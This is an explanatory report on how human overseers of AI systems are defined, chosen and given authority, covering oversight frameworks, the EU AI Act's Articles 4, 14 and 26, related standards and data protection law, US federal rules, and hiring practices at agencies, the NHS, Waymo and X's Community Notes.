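# How human overseers of AI systems are chosen, promoted and given authority

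## What does a human overseer of an AI system do?

A human overseer watches an AI system in operation and steps in when it threatens to cause harm. For example, a radiologist checks the regions that diagnostic software has marked on a brain scan, a hiring manager decides whether to trust a program's score for a job interview, and an air traffic controller accepts or rejects the route that a program recommends. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, need people to do similar work on their own systems.

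The case for human overseers is that AI systems make mistakes, some of which hurt people. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave two examples on the institute's podcast in February 2026: software may misread a lung scan, or rate a man as a likely criminal partly because of the neighbourhood he lives in. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is one reason researchers have recently tried to define the term.

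*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficient level. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when their professional judgment, a set criterion or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the people, train them and give them a place in its structure. An employee who happens to notice a chatbot giving wrong answers has helped the company, but she is not an overseer, because nobody assigned her to monitor the chatbot and there may be no one monitoring it the next day.

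How low the risk must go is a value judgment that legal criteria alone cannot settle, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the 2025 seminar where the framework began. Gaube and colleagues grade success by how much it requires of the human. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires more, because the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it, that is, replace or reject that single output. In the most demanding grade, synergy, the person and the system together outperform either one alone. An overseer can fall short of synergy by rejecting correct outputs as well as by accepting bad ones.

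### Overseers and operators

The framework divides work with an AI system into two layers. The task layer includes the job's goals, the AI system, the workplace rules and the operators, who use the system to do the job. The oversight layer includes the overseers and their own tools and rules. One person can fill both roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with the software's help is an operator, but she acts as an overseer when she rejects a wrong output and reports that the same error keeps coming back.

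Using a system does not by itself make someone an overseer. Langer and colleagues do not count patients who talk to a mental health chatbot as overseers, and suggest that oversight in that setting may need staff in a control room who can follow the conversations and step in. But Gaube and colleagues, in a worked example on automated insulin pumps, list the patient as the main real-time overseer. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that pump patients, unlike chatbot users, are assigned the job of oversight. A clinic prescribes the pump, the manufacturer trains the patient, and the patient has clear authority to switch the automation off.

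AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps using software tools, make it harder to say who counts as an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that developers design agents to ask their users for approval as they work, so the user is also the person who must prevent harm. Under the definition above, this is a weak form of oversight at best, because the user can approve actions but often has no training for the role and no place in any organizational structure.

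### Who sees what, and who can change it

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Their most detailed example is software that reads CT scans of the head. It highlights suspect regions, estimates the probability of a haemorrhage and moves urgent-looking cases up the radiologist's list. It can miss a bleed, and it can raise so many false alarms that people start ignoring them.

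| Layer | Who sits in it | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | One patient's images and history, with the software's flags, heatmaps and confidence scores | That patient's result: ignore, correct or override the output, seek a second opinion, alert the clinical team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Patterns over many cases, weekly or monthly and after incidents: alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | The system and its use: retrain it, redesign the alerts, limit it to certain cases, suspend it |
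| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event reports, negligence claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Permission to operate: order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

The layers exist because some failures are invisible from any one seat. A radiologist who meets a single false alarm cannot tell bad luck from a fault that affects every patient of a certain kind. The safety team can, but only if the logs are complete, and averages can hide an error that a clinician would have found alarming. So the layers depend on escalation, which means passing a case or a concern to someone with more authority or expertise. In the CT example, the radiologist corrects the report in front of her and records the discrepancy. A clinical safety officer reviews the emerging pattern, and a governance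 committee may then restrict the software to certain patient groups. If the problem is serious, the clinical lead suspends the software for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. (EU law calls the organisation that supplies an AI system its provider, here the vendor, and the organisation that uses it the deployer, here the hospital.)

Stop authority is the right to halt a system, or a training run, without first getting permission. It is a larger power than override, and not every overseer in Gaube and colleagues' examples has it. The reporting radiologist can reject any output, but only the systemic layer can suspend the software, and a safety review board may have to decide. If the board must approve a suspension, the person requesting it does not have stop authority. In the hiring example, the manager may ignore an applicant's score, but only technicians and compliance officers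 can stop the scoring module. Air traffic controllers and their supervisors can override a recommendation and also disable a malfunctioning system, because aircraft cannot pause in mid-air.

The co-authors wrote these example documents to try out their own template. The examples illustrate a sensible division of labour but don't show that any hospital follows it. When the team on the hiring case wrote down who was responsible for what, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

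### Approval, supervision and review

Writers on AI often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think these terms obscure the main issue, which is what happens if the human does nothing.

Under approval, the system waits for a person's permission before each action, so nothing happens if the person doesn't respond. Baum and Laux compare that person to a gate. Under supervision, the system acts by default and the person can redirect or stop it, like a switch. The difference is easy to miss on an older scale of automation, where the two are adjacent levels. At level five, the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

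In the third arrangement, review afterwards, a person reads logs every day or every week, too late to change the decisions recorded there, and corrects how the system will behave next time. A delay alone doesn't put a check in this category. If a batch of decisions waits for a weekly check before taking effect, Baum and Laux count the check as delayed supervision.

One vehicle can involve several of these at once. Suppose a self-driving car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The human approves the lane changes and supervises the route. The braking happens too fast for anyone to supervise, but a person may be able to set in advance how sensitive the brakes are, then inspect the results and adjust. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and expect it to matter more as agents act faster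 than people can follow.

An overseer may also be on call rather than watching constantly. Langer and colleagues describe a remote overseer responsible for a whole fleet of autonomous vehicles. The vehicles alert her to critical situations but make split-second decisions themselves. She does other work between alerts and hasn't been following the situation when one arrives, so she needs to know where the vehicle is and why it alerted her before she can make a sensible decision.

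*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real case of overseers reviewing an AI system's output afterwards. It followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students, and each tutor read at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it alter anything students saw, so the feedback changed the model only once. The tutors stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered. A study of eight people on one course is little evidence about overseers in general, but this weakness is inherent in reviewing afterwards, because a review corrects nothing until somebody acts on it.

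Sources disagree over whether approval counts as oversight. Baum and Laux class oversight in the legal sense as supervision, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval as the strongest but slowest form of control, and acknowledges that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It recommends matching the form of control to the stakes, with approval for large sums or vulnerable people and looser supervision elsewhere. Still, both sides accept that approval without scrutiny protects nobody, and Baum and Laux allow that the person who gives approval may also be an overseer.

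*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further. It argues that human checking works for a narrow tool because the person only has to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context they know, whereas a general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself. Checking that analysis properly takes the time, attention and expertise that the organisation bought the model to save, so it is incoherent to promise both full productivity and full human judgment. That seems right if a person must approve every output. The argument is weaker against an organisation that checks a sample, or requires approval only in the most serious cases, and admits that it has traded some safety for speed.

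### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The paper predates today's agents, but its argument is conceptual, and later researchers have continued to use it. Participants in the 2025 seminar adopted the four conditions, and Gaube and colleagues based their own requirements for monitoring and intervention on them.

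*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. The tutors on the statistics course had something close to a pseudo-option for most of the term.

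*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would cause. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it may have to cover social or cultural matters as well as technical ones, because some risks cannot be recognised from technical knowledge alone.

*Self-control* means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Laux cited the Uber test car that killed a person crossing a street in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. He did not excuse her, but he asked why the company had designed such a dull job and why she could have a phone in the car.

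*Fitting intentions* means the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. Somebody who meets the other three conditions but doesn't want to use them this way is useless or even harmful as an overseer. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseeing an admissions system who overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour.

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer must also mean well. A person without causal power is therefore not responsible, whatever her job title, though the public may still blame her. Laux calls this a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The human absorbs the blame and shields the technology, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

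Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, weakens several conditions for effective oversight at once. It grows with the quality of the system. When the system is nearly always right, an overseer can reasonably turn to other work, but if nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes carelessness. The overseer then knows less about each case and may stop seeing checking as part of the job.

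Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder each condition, grouped under technical design, the individual and the environment. The table regroups the main factors by the decision that determines them.

| Condition | Choosing the person | Training | The organisation and its systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Domain expertise, sometimes | Practice in carrying out interventions | Working controls, permission to use them, time to act |
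| Epistemic access | Domain expertise, conscientiousness | Practice on real system errors | Readable outputs and logs, time, a chance to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer |
| Self-control | Conscientiousness | Learning to notice one's own lapses of attention | A job that holds attention and does not exhaust people |
| Fitting intentions | Conscientiousness, motivation, no conflicting interests | Knowing what the role demands | No clash between roles, accountability that does not deter overrides |

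Training appears in every row, but neither training nor careful hiring can supply a missing stop button. Causal power comes mostly from the organisation. Intentions depend more on who is chosen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that interface designers may be unable to prevent people with ill intent from overseeing badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

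An organisation can undermine even a well-chosen overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both guard against unfair selection and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Accountability can also discourage an overseer from stepping in. If she must file a report after every override and doubts that she can justify one, she may let a bad output stand. Sterz and colleagues offer all these factors as examples and did not measure how much each contributes.

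A company can meet every condition on paper. Laux described a company that appoints an overseer, gives her two sheets explaining that bias and errors are bad, and records that she has been instructed. He said the company could find out whether the instructions work only by testing her afterwards, which is slower and costs more than a checklist.

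## What do laws and standards require of overseers?

A company that gives its overseer two sheets of instructions may already comply with Article 4 of the EU AI Act, the part that reaches the most workplaces. The article concerns AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skill a person needs to use an AI system sensibly and recognise its risks. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty. An organisation must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among its staff but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

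Lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on small firms in particular. An employer must still consider what its staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, so giving a receptionist and a radiologist the same training would be hard to defend. But an employer could now argue that it had met its duty by running a course, even if its overseers learned nothing from it.

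Articles 14 and 26 of the Act contain stricter rules on the overseers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that need safety checks under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The 2026 amendments postponed both articles without changing their wording, so neither applies yet.

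### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A hospital that deploys such a system therefore bases its oversight arrangements on a document the provider wrote. The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things.

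| What the overseer must be able to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | How much understanding is enough, and whether monitoring means constant watching or reading logs |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Whether anyone must measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs |
| Interpret the output correctly | What to do when the available tools explain the output poorly |
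| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time she gets, and whether she must justify each override |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Who in the organisation may press the button, and what a safe state is when halting is itself dangerous |

All five abilities are qualified by the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 needs some flexibility because it covers AI used for both brain scans and job interviews. But the provider first judges what is proportionate, and it has a commercial interest in choosing cheap measures. The word "effectively" favors stronger measures. The article sets no threshold for effectiveness, but a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if no overseer could reach the stop button in time. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de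 Reya, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

Article 14 deals mainly with two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, causal power and epistemic access. It touches on self-control only through automation bias, and an overseer can be aware of that bias and still give in to it. Boredom and fatigue depend largely on shifts and workloads, which the provider does not control. The article does not address the overseer's intentions.

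The EU AI Act also gives the overseer no duties of her own. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested the draft law against the problems of public services, criticised it for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The criticism still applies to the final text. The omission has some merit, because placing duties on the organisation makes it harder to use the overseer as a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures she had little control over. But it also means she can't learn from the law what she is supposed to do when a case is unclear.

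### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so another AI system cannot hold the role. These people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define these terms or specify any qualification, hours of training or rank.

*Competence* could mean knowledge of the work or knowledge of the software, and Article 26 does not specify which. A radiologist who recognises a haemorrhage may not know why the program missed it, while an engineer may understand the program's error but be unable to recognise the haemorrhage. A deployer might therefore need both people. *Training* is listed separately from competence, which suggests that the person must be able to do the job as well as hold a certificate of attendance. That reading would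 make Article 26 much stricter than the new Article 4, although no court has yet had to decide the point.

The meaning of *authority* matters most. It might cover only the power to override, or also the power to stop the system. Since the provider must supply some way to halt the system, it would be odd if nobody with oversight duties were allowed to use it. But the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, so a hospital could still allow only the clinical lead to suspend the system. *Support* could mean time, staffing, technical help or a manager who backs an unpopular override. An overseer with too many cases to read properly lacks support on any sensible interpretation, but the article sets no limit on caseload.

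Article 26(2) also sets no requirements for incentives, so an EU overseer whose bonus depends on fast processing could still meet its terms. US bank supervisors have asked for more in their guidance on models. They call for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to change a decision. If an EU overseer reports her employer to the authorities, whistleblower law protects her, rather than Article 26(2).

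Two further duties in Article 26 affect how the layers of oversight connect. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. Because this duty falls on the organisation, someone there needs the power to suspend the system and needs to receive warnings from the people who see individual cases. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, though a safety team looking for a rare error may need a longer record.

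### Two people for one match

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

"Separately" could mean that the second reviewer must not know the first one's answer, or only that each must record a view. The difference matters because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match has a reason to check less carefully. This provision also omits support, which Article 26 adds to the same three qualities.

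The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are among the most obvious uses of the technology. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) still gives the people identified some protection, because it forbids a decision with adverse legal effects that rests solely on the system's output. A single officer could satisfy that requirement, perhaps even without reviewing the output carefully.

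### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of system and when it first reached the market.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
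| AI in machinery | Rules on design to come through machinery law by 2 August 2028; Article 26 does not apply |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before these dates | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were on the market before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption in the last row could matter for years because it applies to a system's type and model, so units sold later also qualify. For example, if a private hospital bought diagnostic software in 2029 with a design from 2027, neither the hospital nor the vendor would owe the oversight duties. But a significant design change ends the exemption, and vendors often update AI products.

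Under an unusual arrangement, the Commission must write the relevant design requirements for high-risk AI into machinery law. These requirements come from the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. Article 26, which contains the duty to appoint competent people with authority, is not among the provisions to be carried over. A factory may therefore receive a robot that its staff can stop but have no duty under the AI Act to choose and train the person who stops it. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap.

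For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. This power does not extend to Article 26. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying both articles, and could use them to explain what "necessary authority" means. Other laws address who may halt a training run at a frontier developer.

### What the standards add

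A provider that follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, a standard for providers' quality management became one of these standards on 14 October 2026.

The human oversight standard, EN 18229-3, is still a draft. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for Part 1, shows that the standards bodies first planned to cover oversight together with logging and transparency. They later gave oversight its own part. Germany's standards body, DIN, released the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August, with comments due by 7 October. DIN charges from €105.20 for the draft, but anyone can read the table of contents.

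That table shows which subjects the drafters chose, but not the requirements themselves. The drafters sort oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. They have no category for approval before each action, which fits Baum and Laux's view that oversight in the legal sense is supervision. Biometric identification is again the exception, with a clause on technical means to stop unreviewed matches from getting through.

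Several of the draft's clauses deal with matters that Article 14 leaves vague: how quickly an overseer must react, systems too fast for real-time intervention, overload, conflict, and the review of oversight assignments. The draft also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it. A firm duty to test would go well beyond Article 14, because a provider would have to find out whether people catch the system's errors.

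The draft is less promising on who should be appointed as an overseer. The only clause headed as a competency requirement covers people who review biometric matches, and another clause covers their independence. For other overseers, the draft includes training material. This is because the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft. An employer deciding whom to appoint under Article 26 may find little help in it.

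ISO/IEC 42105, drafted by a partnership of two international standards organisations, has a wider scope (ISO/IEC, 2025). It offers organisations of every type guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems throughout a system's life. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and the draft was open for public comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Because it is guidance, an organisation can adopt it in part or ignore it, and following it does not bring the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised European standard does.

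### The test in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations can avoid the restriction by involving a human, but under regulators' 2018 guidelines the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

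This test is narrower than Article 26 but easier to apply, because "authority" means authority over the decision in front of the reviewer, and a court can ask whether she ever changed one. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, so putting a loan officer at the end of the process may not take the score outside Article 22.

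A company that passes the test is exempt from Article 22, which gives it a reason to appoint a reviewer whether or not she improves the decisions. The test also concerns decisions about individuals, so it doesn't require anyone to look for patterns across thousands of cases, which is the work of the systemic layer.

### The American memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget, which supervises US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires each agency to have a chief AI officer, and many agencies have given the role to someone who already held another post. The memorandum also gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

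The practices require operators to have enough training to interpret and act on the system's output and to manage its risks. The agency must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. Among other things, it must test the system before deployment and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

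The memorandum is clearer than the EU's rules about who answers for AI in the organisation, but vaguer about the individual overseer. It requires training for operators but, unlike the EU's rules, doesn't require that the person assigned to oversight have the necessary authority. The chief AI officer, who is in charge of the safeguards, can waive a minimum practice in writing if it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency must report waivers to the budget office. The rules are also easy to replace, as happened when M-25-21 superseded a memorandum that was about a year old.

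### Do such rules ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, while others required that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice or that human involvement be meaningful. Green concluded that nearly all of these policies depend on the unchecked assumption that people can do the overseeing, which he thinks is mistaken.

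The studies he reviewed suggested that they often cannot. People deferred to automated advice too readily, and when they overrode it, they often made the result worse. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help. This evidence is now historical. It comes largely from risk scores and older decision aids, and Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Newer systems do not obviously make the overseer's task easier, and if *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* is right, general-purpose models make it harder.

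Green also objects that if overseers can't catch the errors, a rule requiring them makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to stop it. Courts can support this arrangement. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, as long as the score came with written warnings about its limits and did not determine the sentence. The court relied on judges to give the score the right weight, without evidence that they could.

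*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Green and claims that there is no evidence that oversight works at all. Green's claim is easier to defend because it concerns the tasks that policies assign to people and allows for oversight arrangements that pass a test.

His alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, requires an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision before adopting it, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public must then have a chance to review the justification and evidence, and the agency can go ahead only after democratic approval. For example, an agency could not cite oversight by caseworkers as a reason to use a benefits algorithm without evidence that caseworkers notice its mistakes.

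Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the fullest reply to critics of mandatory human oversight. Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and may have bad incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making them effective. But he argues that democracies have long given power to fallible people and used institutions to limit the damage. He proposes that overseers should likewise have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide some matters collectively. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is a small example of this approach.

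This reply works against the view that human oversight is hopeless. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe support it, since we can learn little about what a well-equipped overseer could do from one with no time and no working controls. The reply answers Green's point about timing less well. Laux's safeguards would make bad oversight easier to notice and correct once a system is running, but Green wants the evidence before anyone is exposed to the system. That seems the better rule for decisions about prison or welfare benefits.

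The AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe their human oversight measures in the assessment. They do not have to show that the measures work, and the public has no vote on the result. The clause on testing for automation bias in EN 18229-3 could partly make up for this if the final version requires providers to test their systems with the kind of people who will oversee them.

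## Who takes oversight roles, and on what grounds are they chosen?

EU law will require organisations to appoint competent people as overseers, but leaves them to decide how to find them. In practice, organisations add the duties to someone's existing job, require a professional qualification, hire people specially or accept volunteers. The choice affects what kind of person gets the role and how much anyone knows about their ability to do it.

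### Adding the duties to an existing job

The US federal government mostly gave AI oversight to officials it already employed. Since 2024 it has required agencies to name a chief AI officer, and memorandum M-25-21 kept the requirement. The officer coordinates and promotes the agency's use of AI and manages the risks. These duties belong to the systemic and compliance layers of oversight, and the officer would not normally check individual outputs.

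Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for the chief AI officers of 266 agencies in October 2024 and found 80 on official websites. Of these, 71 also held another post, most often chief information officer or chief data officer. The Justice Department appointed the only one who came from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs.

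The rules at the time called for both rank and expertise. At the 24 major agencies, the chief AI officer had to belong to the senior civil service or hold an equivalent position. Expertise was harder to find. Of the 80 officers, 32 had a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 34 had one in another field such as business or the humanities, and the rest had published no details. Three of the 80 held doctorates in computer science. Although 45 had worked in technology outside government, only a minority of them had worked specifically on AI. One officer told the researchers that the chief AI officers' council had too little knowledge of AI.

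In interviews, chief AI officers defended the double posts as practical. They said that deadlines were tight, money was short, and an insider already knew the agency's systems and the people who ran them. In a small agency, the work might not fill a full-time job. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post, because they also had to answer questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press. Excluding the Defense Department, the agencies that requested money for the chief AI officer's office asked for an average of $270,000, which would pay for very few staff.

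Later evidence suggests that chief AI officers still commonly hold a second post and have become harder to identify. In the summer of 2025, FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of roughly two dozen officials on the council. Five were also chief information officers, five held data leadership posts and three were chief technology officers. The government no longer published its own list of the officers, and the Justice and Interior departments declined to name theirs. The health department had earlier chosen a Yale undergraduate as its acting chief AI officer.

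GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated in October 2026, covers 25 agencies. It lists the officer in charge of AI as unknown at six and as acting at seven others. Two years earlier, all 24 major agencies had publicly named someone. "Unknown" may mean only that the agency has not announced a name, but outsiders still have nobody to hold responsible. At the Federal Trade Commission, one man is acting chief information officer, acting chief data officer and chief "super intelligence" officer (President Trump ordered agencies to use that term in place of AI).

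### Requiring a professional qualification

The health service in England reserves a central oversight role for clinicians. Its safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it, each require a clinical safety officer. Under the 2018 versions, this officer must be a suitably experienced clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, who has current professional registration and knows how to manage risk in clinical settings. The officer is responsible for making sure that the organisation identifies a system's hazards, keeps a log of them and documents the case that the system is safe enough to use.

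Registration makes the officer accountable to someone other than her employer. A doctor who signs off an unsafe system may have to answer to the medical regulator, which can end her career. She can also recognise harm to patients that an engineer might overlook. But a manufacturer's officer still works for a company that wants to sell the product, and registration cannot remove that commercial pressure.

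The standards cover AI because they cover health software in general, and they don't require knowledge of machine learning. A nurse who understands clinical risk well may not know that a model can perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner. Her registration also doesn't show that she would notice a haemorrhage the model missed, and the hospital still depends on the radiologist who reads the scan to catch it.

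### Hiring people for the role

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, hires remote assistants to advise its cars in ambiguous situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. The whole workforce must be larger, since the service runs day and night.

These assistants are overseers only in a limited sense. They answer a car's questions within seconds but do not monitor it, and the car may reject their advice. They resemble the on-call vehicle-fleet overseer that Langer and colleagues described, but have less power. The case is still useful because Waymo described its hiring criteria in some detail after Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff.

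According to Waymo's letter to the senator, about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. All need a driving licence and at least five years with a clean driving record. They must also pass criminal and drug checks and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Assistants in the Philippines need upper-intermediate English and a licence valid there, but not a US licence.

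After passing these checks, a new assistant must pass a certification test for each type of request before answering real ones. The software blocks assistants from using tools they have not been certified for. Only Waymo's most senior assistants, all of whom work in the United States, handle collisions and other complex events.

Other companies look for somewhat different people. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, has retrained some of its own vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences. Tesla looks for experience in ride-hailing or other vehicle work, while Zoox, another robotaxi company, looks for strong computer and communication skills. AI developers also hire contractors to review their models' outputs.

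*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the seven companies' answers and criticises Waymo for being the only one to use assistants overseas. It argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US test, because the rules of the road differ. The concern is reasonable, although Waymo says it trains the overseas assistants in local road rules. The report is a politician's case for regulation and does not show that assistants with US licences make fewer mistakes.

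*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one serious mistake by a remote assistant based in the United States. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and was picking up children. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

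Markey's office asks whether this assistant held a US licence. The report criticises the licences of staff other than Waymo's US staff, so a foreign licence is unlikely to explain the mistake. The investigators have not yet said why the assistant got it wrong. The assistant may have seen a poor image or answered carelessly, and more rigorous hiring might have made no difference.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how common such errors are or compare the companies' hiring criteria.

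### Accepting volunteers

The social network X relies on volunteers to judge proposed notes in Community Notes, a programme that lets users suggest short corrections to misleading posts. In July 2025 X began a pilot that allowed AI programs to propose notes too, but left human contributors to decide which ones the public sees. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by Li, De and colleagues (2025), explains the reasoning: AI can write far more notes than people can, but people should remain the judges.

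X requires little of new volunteers. When the pilot launched, they needed a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent violations of the site's rules. They did not need to know anything about a post's subject. Before they could write notes, they had to build a record of rating other people's notes in line with the eventual verdict. This tests performance, but it rewards agreement with other raters, who may all be wrong.

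The programme compensates for weak selection of individual contributors by showing a note only if contributors whose past ratings differed agree that it is helpful. Laux's proposal that overseers should decide some matters collectively rests on a similar idea.

Volunteers fit the definition of an overseer less well than employees do. X does not assign notes to particular people, so a bad note may wait a long time for enough ratings. This delay is harmless while unrated notes stay hidden, but it would be dangerous in a hospital, where someone has to review scans promptly. Li and colleagues also warn that large numbers of AI-written notes could overwhelm raters.

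### Who oversees AI in ordinary companies?

These cases are better documented than most and do not show what a typical employer does. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 and published the results in *The state of AI* in March 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. On average, these respondents named two leaders who shared the responsibility.

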